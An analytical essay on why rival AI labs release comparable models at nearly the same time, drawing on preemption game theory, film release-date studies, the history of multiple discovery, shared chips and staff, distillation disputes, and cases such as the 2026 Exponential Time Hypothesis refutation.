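*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) is the classic analysis of going first. Two identical firms can each adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time, and whoever adopts first takes some of the other's profits until the other follows. In Jennifer Reinganum's earlier model, the firms commit to their adoption dates at the outset. One adopts early, the other adopts late, and the early firm earns more. Fudenberg and Tirole let each firm watch the other and react. Neither is then willing to adopt second, because it could adopt just before its rival and take the larger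 profit. The first adoption moves earlier until going first is worth no more than going second.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose two labs have finished models, and the best day to launch, leaving aside the rival, is the same for both. Launching first is worth an extra $G$ to a lab. Launching $t$ weeks too early costs $kt^2$, because of bugs, missing features and too few servers. If the lab that launches second does so on the best day and earns $V$, the first earns

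$$V + G - kt^2$$

Let $G$ be \$10 million and $k$ be \$0.4 million. If one lab plans to launch on the best day, the other can launch a day earlier, gain almost the full \$10 million and lose almost nothing by the haste. The first lab then has the same reason to go a day earlier still. The undercutting stops when $kt^2 = G$, or

$$t = \sqrt{G/k} = \sqrt{10/0.4} = 5 \text{ weeks}$$

At that point, launching early has cost the full \$10 million, so the lab that goes first is no better off than the one that goes second. Doubling the prize moves the launch from five weeks early to about seven, not ten, because each extra week costs more than the last. The formula also applies only if both models are ready. A lab whose model has been ready for only two weeks can launch at most two weeks early, whatever the prize.

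Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if going first brings only a small gain, both firms may do better to wait and adopt together later. A lab that keeps a finished model in reserve can respond to a rival's release within minutes, so going first gives the rival only a few minutes of exclusive attention. Two well-prepared labs might therefore both wait for the best day to launch, and a same-day cluster could be a sign that neither is hurrying. However, the result depends on each firm seeing what the other does and knowing its costs, whereas labs hide how far along their models are, and in 2022 a rumour was enough to prompt OpenAI to act.

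Going first can bring more than publicity. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI followed a week later, although many advisers had expected OpenAI to go first. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D. A. Davidson, told Reuters that the first company to list gets to set how a frontier AI company reports its finances. According to Daily Sabah's text of the Reuters investigation, executives at both companies had pressed their advisers for information about the rival, and some banks that worked for both had put up internal barriers to stop leaks. Labs can learn about each other's model launches in similar ways, through early customers who buy from several labs, reporters with advance briefings and traces of new models in billing records.

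A company with a model ready has good reason to release it right after a rival's when customers are about to choose. Each day the rival looks like the clear leader, businesses may sign contracts with it and developers may rebuild their software around its product. The company that releases second can also choose its comparisons after seeing the rival's results, as OpenAI could with GPT-5.6 after Fable's release. Waiting for a quieter week would get the launch more attention but leave the rival unchallenged until then.

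Film distributors are usually advised to avoid opening against rivals, because a film earns much of its money in its first weeks and two big films on one weekend split the audience. Ticket sales in American cinemas peak in summer and around holidays, partly because more people want to go then and partly because distributors save their best films for those weeks. In *Seasonality in the U.S. Motion Picture Industry* (2007), the Stanford economist Liran Einav separated the two effects by comparing how the same films sold in different weeks, allowing for the usual decline as a film ages. Underlying demand accounted for about two thirds of the seasonal swing in sales, and the number and quality of the films on offer accounted for the rest.

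In *Not All Rivals Look Alike* (2010), Einav modeled the choice of release date as a game in which each film distributor weighs the appeal of a popular weekend against competition from rivals who also want it. He estimated that distributors release too many films on big holiday weekends, and that moving some of them by one or two weeks would raise box-office revenue. So firms can release too close together for their own good even when they know that crowding reduces revenue.

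AI labs might bunch their releases more than film distributors do for two reasons. Distributors announce their dates months ahead and can move when a rival claims the same weekend, whereas labs usually announce a launch on the day or a few days before, so rivals usually don't know which dates to avoid. Google's conference was an exception, but OpenAI used the advance notice to launch close to it. Also, a film loses most of its audience within weeks, while a model earns subscriptions and usage fees until a better one replaces it, so sharing the first day's headlines hurts a lab less. A small company with a weaker model would still benefit from avoiding the big labs' launch days, as distributors of small films avoid a blockbuster's weekend.

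### How far a company can move a date

These episodes suggest that a company can bring a flagship model's release forward by only days or a few weeks, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.2, because it must already have trained the model and given it to testers. OpenAI brought ChatGPT forward by more because it built ChatGPT on an old model.

There is no hard limit on how long a lab can delay a finished model, but the longer it waits, the further the model falls behind the competition. At the frontier's recent pace, a model held for eight weeks loses about two ECI points against its competitors. GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 3.2 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro, so a lab that held a finished model for two months to wait for a rival's launch would lose roughly two thirds of an improvement that size. A delay purely for effect is therefore likely to last days or weeks. Longer delays need a stronger reason,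 such as the safety work that occupied OpenAI in August 2026, when it had Astra for at least 33 days before releasing it.

Together, these shifts can be large compared with the gaps between rivals. If one company brings a launch forward by two weeks and another holds its model for 33 days, the interval between their releases changes by nearly seven weeks, about as long as a model typically stays at the top of the ECI. Two labs' choice of dates can therefore entirely determine which of them releases a comparable model first, even when one had the capability more than a month earlier.

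Three people familiar with the decision told Reuters that around late 2024 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, redirected researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. These models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released its first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 165 days later, on 24 February 2025. Anthropic could choose which day in February to launch, but it could not have launched in September because it had not yet trained the model.

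## What studies of multiple discovery found

Rival labs often have comparable models ready at the same time. This is part of an older puzzle about multiple discovery, the sociologists' term for two or more people or groups independently making the same finding or invention. If multiple discovery is common, similar models from different labs need no special explanation, and losing one lab might change little.

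### The first lists

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of multiple discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They collected nearly 150 cases from histories of astronomy, mathematics, physics, biology and mechanical invention. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Adams and Leverrier both predicted the planet Neptune, and four astronomers found sunspots in 1611. Ogburn thought that an invention depends mainly on what people already know how to make. Once people had the boat and the steam engine, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat. He was less sure about the wheel, which he believed people had invented only once.

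The number of cases in the list is more impressive than how close together their dates are. Of the first 31 entries, which cover astronomy and much of the mathematics, only 14 give the same year for every discoverer. In eight of the 31, the first and last discoverers are more than ten years apart. The list credits one theorem about hexagons to Pascal in 1639 and Bessel in 1820.

Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, studied 264 multiple discoveries in more detail with Elinor Barber. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he counted 179 with two discoverers, 51 with three, 17 with four, six with five and 11 with six or more. In about a fifth of the cases the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they were ten or more years apart.

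Merton concluded from this that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 paper. On this view, the discoveries that need explaining are those with only one discoverer. Often the explanation is that other scientists were working on the problem and stopped when they read that someone had solved it.

But a list of successes can't show that a discovery was bound to happen. Merton himself noted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed. If only a few people had been trying, he wrote, the discovery might not have been inevitable, at least for some time.

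### The chance account

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price modeled missed and duplicate discoveries by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for an apple in a tree with 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples attract no hands, 368 attract one, 184 attract two, and 80 attract three or more. In this model, duplicates arise by chance, and no particular apple is certain to be picked.

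Suppose that many people attempt a discovery independently, each with a small chance of success, and that the average number of successes is $m$. The number of people who succeed then follows the Poisson distribution, which also described the chance coincidences between release dates:

$$P(k) = \frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}$$

The chance that nobody succeeds is $e^{-m}$, and the chance that exactly one person does is $m e^{-m}$. Discoveries that nobody makes never reach the history books, so the share of known discoveries with more than one discoverer is

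$$1 - \frac{m e^{-m}}{1 - e^{-m}}$$

| Average successes, *m* | Nobody makes the discovery | One person makes it | Two or more make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

In a Poisson model where each possible discovery is made once on average ($m = 1$), 42% of known discoveries are multiples, yet 37% of possible discoveries never happen. A historian who saw only the discoveries that were made could easily conclude that progress was inevitable.

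The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found in 1978 that this model predicted almost all of the variation in the Merton and the Ogburn–Thomas counts, according to *Abstracts 1-199*, his summaries of his own papers. He concluded that many attempts fail completely, and that luck matters too much for either inevitability or the "great genius" theory to hold up. A year later he ran four tests on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. The chance explanation did best, followed by the theory that discoveries come from the spirit of the times.

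The fit to Merton's counts is good but not perfect. The value of $m$ that best matches them is about 1.4.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's count | Poisson prediction, *m* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 156 |
| 3 | 51 | 73 |
| 4 | 17 | 26 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 2 |

There are more pairs, and far more discoveries with six or more discoverers, than a constant $m$ would produce. One would expect this if $m$ varied, with a few problems attracting many researchers and most attracting very few.

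Variation in $m$ also makes it harder to separate chance from the spirit of the times as explanations for multiples. Suppose that half of all ideas are impossible for now because some prerequisite is missing, so their $m$ is 0, and the other half have an $m$ of 2. The average is still 1, but multiples make up 69% of discoveries, compared with 42% if every idea had an $m$ of 1. Chance determines who finds each of the ideas that the state of knowledge makes possible. Simonton later moved towards a similar combination, with chance as the main cause and logic, genius and the times helping or constraining it.

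The column for discoveries that nobody makes is the least certain part of the account, because no one can count them. Different chance models can fit the record of multiple discoveries equally well and still give different estimates of how many discoveries everyone missed.

### What *m* means for a handful of labs

For AI labs, $m$ is the number of labs trying to reach a capability multiplied by their average chance of success in a given period. With five labs, $m$ can't be more than 5, and it can reach 3 only if their average chance is 60%. The Poisson formula assumes many people, each with a small chance, so with so few labs it is better to calculate the exact probabilities.

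| Each lab's chance within a year | *m* | Nobody succeeds | Multiples as a share of capabilities reached | Nobody succeeds if one of the five stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 59% | 20% | 66% |
| 20% | 1 | 33% | 39% | 41% |
| 60% | 3 | 1% | 92% | 3% |

If rivals nearly always match one another, $m$ is probably high, and losing one lab makes little difference to whether any lab reaches the capability within the year. This assumes that the labs are equally good. If one lab has a 60% chance and the other four have 10% each, $m$ is still 1, but the chance that nobody succeeds rises from 26% to 66% when the strong lab stops. Merton similarly argued that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, so without the genius the discoveries would still come, but from many people instead of one.

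$m$ looks high for overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and by 17 February 2026 models from Google, Anthropic and xAI had passed that score. Merton would have counted four discoverers within about six months if the three followers had worked independently.

None of this explains same-day launches. Suppose $m = 3$ and each lab's hazard rate is constant through the year. After the first lab succeeds, the next takes about 100 days on average, and the chance that it succeeds within two days is 2%. Independent work with a high chance of success can therefore produce many matching models that are months apart.

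### How often it happens

The early lists contain no failures and no ordinary discoveries, so they can't show how often multiple discovery happens. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews later studies that tried to estimate this. The earliest was Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists. About 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5% per project.

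The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2020) found a better source of data in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, a team normally deposits its structure in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until the paper appears. Hill and Stein could see these deposits, so they could tell when two teams had independently finished work on the same or a closely related protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

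Scientists overestimated the penalty for being second. Most teams that were beaten to publication still published, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations than the winners' papers. The penalty grew with the time between the two publications. These teams had finished their work before they learned of the rival, so the figure is weak evidence about teams that start after the result is public.

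Michaël Bikard (2020) looked for "idea twins", pairs of papers that report the same discovery. His algorithm found 10,927 pairs by searching PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers that other scientists repeatedly cite side by side in the same brackets. The twins had similar wording and close publication dates, and journals often printed them back to back in one issue.

Bikard was looking for pairs of papers he could compare, not estimating a rate, and his method misses many pairs. It counts a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and three papers that cite both are available in full. The 10,927 pairs he found equal about 0.04% of the 29.3 million papers PubMed held. Even if only one paper in 100 could have qualified, the rate would be below 4%.

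When a journal publishes two papers on the same discovery back to back, the shared date reflects an editor's decision, and the two teams may have finished months apart. A model's release date is a similarly poor guide to when it was ready if the company held it for a rival's launch.

The rates from patents are lower still. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, and the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy compared the 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 with about 6.3 million successful applications and got a rate of 0.02%. He also estimated that inventors reinvent up to 8% of patented inventions within ten years, but he put little weight on that number because it may include people who copied a patent and failed to disguise it.

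By contrast, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that two or more independent teams had come up with almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. He retold the histories of inventions such as the light bulb, the telephone and the aeroplane, and drew on earlier surveys covering hundreds of technologies. Edison, for instance, found a better filament for a lamp that others had already developed. This evidence comes from case histories and existing lists of famous inventions, so it shows how often those had rival inventors, but not how often inventions in general did.

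In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter checked about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 for independent efforts. He took them from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, a fairer test because the list was compiled for another purpose. He found independent efforts for 105 of them, or 55%. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor had succeeded or come close. The rate didn't vary much between kinds of invention or, as far as he could tell from noisy data, between decades.

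In the formula, Hill and Stein's 2.9% corresponds to an $m$ of about 0.06, and Potter's 38% to about 0.9. That fifteenfold difference makes sense if important problems attract more people. In the data Hill and Stein used, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

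The difference also affects how soon someone else would make a discovery if the original discoverer had not. Clancy calculated that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. At 10% a year, which he thought plausible for important ideas, that falls to 12%. He suspects that the most vulnerable ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

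Building a more capable general-purpose AI model is an extreme case of a goal whose importance is obvious in advance. On that ground alone, Potter's rate is a better guide to frontier models than the 2–3% rate found in ordinary science.

### Same thing, chosen cases, borrowed ideas

Critics have long complained that many "multiples" aren't the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas admitted that Laplace's theory of how the solar system formed was more detailed than Kant's, and they left out the circulation of the blood because the two claimants' contributions were too different. Scerri (2015), in *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, counts at least six discoverers over seven years, but a stricter historian might call several of them forerunners.

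Potter's figures depend heavily on the definition. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, but he probably never built one and almost certainly could not have with the materials of the day. Potter counts this among the 105 as an earlier description. Leaving out descriptions and failed attempts lowers the share from 55% to 38%, so the objection removes about a third of the cases but still leaves many.

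The complaint that authors choose their examples is stronger, and it means the early lists can't show how often multiple discovery happens. It applies less to Hill and Stein, who had a nearly complete record of one field. Potter's sample falls in between. He didn't choose the inventions, but their fame may inflate his count, since historians search harder for rival inventors of the telephone than of a minor valve. He acknowledged that this would be hard to check because few people write about minor inventions.

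Independence is the hardest thing to establish. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. Potter excluded cases that seemed purely derivative, but he generally accepted historians' judgment that the others were independent. He also kept cases where an inventor may have known that somebody else was working on the same problem.

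Inventors sometimes don't know whether they came up with an idea independently. Merton gives the example of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, whose 1956 textbook numbered its tables by page. A reader wrote to say that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that the handbook was probably in his office, left there by a predecessor, and that he might have seen the idea and forgotten it.

The best way to tell whether rivals worked independently is to look at work they could not have seen. The confidential deposits that Hill and Stein studied meet this condition fairly well, although a team might still hear at a conference that another was close. A change in patent law provides another check. When the American patent office began to publish applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%.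 Some inventors had evidently been duplicating work they didn't know about. But most of the overlap remained, and much of that could come from people who knew of the earlier invention or could have looked it up.

Wars offer a harsher test of the idea that discoveries are simply "in the air", because they cut scientists off from one another. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to enemy scientists' work fell by 85%. Clancy describes how the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended, which suggests that the two sides did not carry on finding the same things.

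During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. People seem to make the same discoveries partly because they read the same papers, so multiple discovery is evidence of shared knowledge as much as of inevitability.

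### From discoveries to AI models

Several of these findings apply to AI labs with little adjustment. The labs' goals are obvious and valuable, which raises $m$, and all the labs share many starting materials. A second success also keeps much of its value, as it does for scooped biologists, so a lab that learns of a rival's progress has good reason to finish its own model. The idea of "the same discovery" carries over less easily, because a frontier model is a product that combines many ideas.

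Two models can score almost the same without containing the same ideas. In an invented example, two labs each have an independent 50% chance of finding each of 100 equally useful improvements. Each lab finds about 50, and their totals typically differ by only about six, but they have only about 25 improvements in common. Adding up many small advances makes the totals similar even when few of the advances are made by more than one lab.

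This helps explain why rivals are often close on a general index, and it means their closeness is poor evidence that any particular idea was inevitable. The explanation also depends on no single improvement being much bigger than the others. Reasoning models were a bigger step than most, and Anthropic's first came months after OpenAI's.

Scientists also differ from AI labs in how they respond to a rival's success. A scientist who reads that someone has solved a problem usually moves on to another, so the historical record probably undercounts multiple discoveries. AI labs keep going after a rival has launched, because customers will pay for a second good model. Almost every advance by a leader is therefore repeated, often by people who have used the leader's product and know that the goal is within reach. Those repeats are closer to Hancock's vulcanized rubber, which he developed after examining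 a sample of Goodyear's, than to Newton and Leibniz's independent invention of calculus.

The historical evidence also covers a different timescale from near-simultaneous AI releases. Most of Merton's multiples were more than a year apart, and he treated them as strong evidence that science would have advanced without any particular scientist. In the best-known near-exact coincidence, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone within hours of each other on 14 February 1876. Their filing times don't show when either man worked out how to build one.

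## Shared chips, shared ideas and copying among AI labs

Leading AI labs buy chips from the same few manufacturers, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. They can also copy from a rival's finished model by buying access and questioning it millions of times, which competing scientists can seldom do. Whether two labs reached a result independently depends on which chips, papers, staff and model answers each had, and when.

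### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computation behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With growth that fast, a large difference in resources becomes a fairly short delay. If a lab can afford only half its rival's training run, and both labs grow at the usual rate, it can match that run after

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 5} \approx 0.43 \text{ years}$$

or about five months. A lab with a tenth of the computing power would need about 17 months.

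Better methods can make up for having fewer chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that estimate, a lab with half its rival's chips would roughly match the rival's performance if its methods were eight months ahead.

Part of the growth in AI computing power comes from better chips, which any lab with enough money can buy. Epoch AI's study of AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, so each accounted for about half of the growth.

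New chips reach the big buyers over several months. Amazon, Microsoft and Google opened Nvidia's H100 to ordinary cloud customers in July, August and September 2023. The cloud company CoreWeave offered the GB200, a later Nvidia system for large clusters, in February 2025, followed by Microsoft in March and Amazon in July. These dates are a rough guide to when labs get chips, since a lab with a large contract may get them before ordinary customers.

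The labs don't all use the same chips. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3 Codex on GB200 systems, Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. The flagship models that the three companies released in February 2026 still scored within two ECI points of one another, so labs evidently don't need identical hardware to get close results.

The labs depend on many of the same suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of their AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the high-speed memory used with them, so a shortage at either stage holds back all the labs at once. The labs also raise money in the same markets at the same time. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest data centers serving Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI would each reach about a gigawatt of power between January and July 2026.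 Such similar timing is a good reason to expect similar models within the same year.

### Ideas

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, in a 2017 paper. Labs have since become more secretive. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

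Firms may not be able to keep their projects secret for long. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms and found that when a firm decided to develop a major new product or process, rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months. They knew in some detail how a new product worked within about a year of its development. Since a major innovation often took three years or more, rivals had a better than even chance of hearing about it before the firm was halfway through.

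Those are managers' estimates from a slower industry. Knowing how something works also doesn't mean being able to make it. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner (1981) found that imitators took about 70% as long as the original innovators had, so a leak shortens the follower's work but doesn't eliminate it.

OpenAI's reasoning models fit Mansfield's pattern fairly well. In November 2023, almost ten months before o1-preview came out, Reuters reported that the company was working on a project called Q*, which some staff thought was a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the middle of 2024 every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think.

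Staff also carry ideas between labs when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies have their headquarters in California, which doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in Britain from working for a rival for up to a year, which suggests that the company thinks their knowledge stays valuable for about that long.

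Knowing which ideas failed can be as useful as knowing which one worked. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models. A researcher who moves to another lab can tell colleagues there which experiments to skip, without taking any documents.

### Three near-simultaneous results

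The cases below differ in how much the second lab could have known about the first.

| Result | Dates | What both labs could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning models | DeepSeek R1 and Kimi k1.5, both 20 January 2025 | OpenAI's o1-preview, public since 12 September 2024, and published research on reinforcement learning |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI, 19 July 2025; Google DeepMind, 21 July | The same exam, on 15 and 16 July, and a year of public work on reasoning models |
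| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Anthropic found its algorithm on 16 October 2026 and posted it on the 27th (UTC); OpenAI announced its own on the 26th | Decades of published theory and, from 6 October, hundreds of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts |

DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day, 130 days after o1-preview. Both companies trained their models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Both tried or considered more elaborate methods, such as searching through a tree of possible reasoning steps, but left them out. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and k1.5 scored 77.5%, a difference of less than one problem.

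OpenAI had given other labs some help. When it released o1-preview, it wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It published a few examples of the model's reasoning but hid the rest from users. It didn't publish the training recipe, but much of that was already public. DeepSeek had described its own reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

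Moonshot and DeepSeek appear to have been following OpenAI in parallel with a common deadline, which makes their shared release date less surprising. Moonshot showed its first reasoning model for mathematics on 16 November 2024 and DeepSeek previewed R1 on 20 November, so each had something working about ten weeks after OpenAI's launch. Both also had an obvious reason to finish before the Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January 2025.

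The exam date explains why OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their mathematics olympiad results at nearly the same time. Each lab gave a model the six problems that human contestants had faced on 15 and 16 July 2025, and each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Google DeepMind had the official graders mark its answers, while OpenAI used three former medallists. The announcements came two days apart because the labs interpreted differently the organisers' request that AI companies not draw attention away from the students.

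The identical scores are weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem. Each problem is worth seven points, and both models solved the first five and failed the sixth, which only a handful of the 630 contestants solved. Two models of quite different ability would get the same score if both could solve the first five problems but not the much harder sixth.

The labs' similar methods are more informative. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal level using systems that worked in a formal proof language and took up to three days on some problems. In 2025 both labs used general language models that wrote ordinary prose proofs within the contest's limit of four and a half hours a day. Both credited reinforcement learning and ways of letting the model think longer or along several lines at once. Other companies were close behind. The start-up Harmonic announced a gold-level score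 on 28 July, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported a silver one. Evidently, a method that several labs could apply had become good enough during the same year, though no one outside the labs knows which reached that point first.

**The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part logical conditions, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In symbols, there was supposed to be some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained that OpenAI's algorithm takes about

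$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, so no such $c$ exists.

According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens without human input. Anthropic posted the paper at 05:12 UTC on 27 October (the evening of the 26th in California), hours after OpenAI's announcement, and described the two results as independent and concurrent.

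It is less clear when OpenAI's model found its proof. The manuscript's file name contains the date 25 October, but the discovery must have come earlier. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company asking outside experts how to release its results, and those conversations took place before the announcement. Either lab could have been first. Anthropic's model found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the discovery wasn't a response to it. The dates also suggest that the announcement affected when Anthropic published.

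Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. If two discoveries had come at random times over the next 27 years, the chance of them coming within ten days of each other would be about 0.2%. Something must have made the problem solvable for both labs at about the same time, and the obvious explanation is that both had recently built models good enough to solve it. The 0.2% also exaggerates the coincidence, because nobody picked this problem in advance. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on the night of 6 October that settled 372 major open problems. If both labs were working through the same famous problems that autumn, they were likely to solve at least one of them within days of each other.

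Those manuscripts could also have been a shared input. They were released ten days before the Claude model found its algorithm and included a faster method for multiplying matrices. Anthropic's paper cites earlier work on tensors, the mathematical objects behind such methods. This is only a hint, since the cited work was public long before the manuscripts were released. Both algorithms also count the solutions to a formula, which is harder than deciding whether one exists, so the two methods may be related.

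Once a proof is public, others can rework it within days. By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, as Computational Complexity noted.

### Distillation

A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher". Training adjusts the student to reduce

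$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for word $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8% as the capital of Australia, the student learns the right answer and also which wrong answer is tempting.

A company distils a rival's model by sending it many prompts and training its own model on the answers. The company usually sees only the text, not the probabilities the rival's model gave to each possible word, so the training target is 1 for the word that appeared and 0 for the others. Text that shows the rival model's reasoning is more useful for training than a bare answer, so several labs hide or summarise that reasoning.

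Copying can take very little data and compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, about seven chip-hours. The resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics.

But the Alibaba model was already strong, and the examples mostly taught it to use what it knew. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters at first thought the imitations were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but the imitations had barely improved on tasks outside the training examples. They had learned ChatGPT's style and very little of its knowledge.

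American companies have complained about distillation for some time. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* describes a memo in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models, and an attempt to extract how Google's Gemini reasons by sending it more than 100,000 prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

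The US government took up the charge on 8 September 2026, when three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones.

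Chinese officials had reportedly already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States. Reuters reported this in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), along with disagreement about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the American view supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese one protects the companies' reputation.

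The technical evidence supports the second view better, though it can't settle the matter. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model, so distilled text can't replace the expensive first stage of training. It could still matter a lot in the later stages, where small amounts of good data have a large effect. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the recent progress comes from those stages. DeepSeek's savings on hardware, which it described in detail in its papers, had to come from its own engineers, because a model's answers don't show how its developer arranged the computation.

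Timing also limits how much distillation can explain. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 about a week after Claude Opus 4.6, and some users treated it as a cheap substitute. A week is too short to copy a new model through distillation, and nobody has suggested that Z.ai did so. Distillation by Chinese companies also can't explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close to one another.

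### Telling independent arrival from following

As with the protein structures that Hill and Stein studied, the best evidence of independence is that a lab had its result before its rival's became public. Anthropic's date of 16 October meets this standard, but the two Chinese reasoning models do not. However, labs choose which dates to publish, and while a computer can check a proof of a theorem, it can't check a company's claim about when its model found the proof. A lab could easily fix this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the proof at the time. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the proof and that only the same file could later reproduce.

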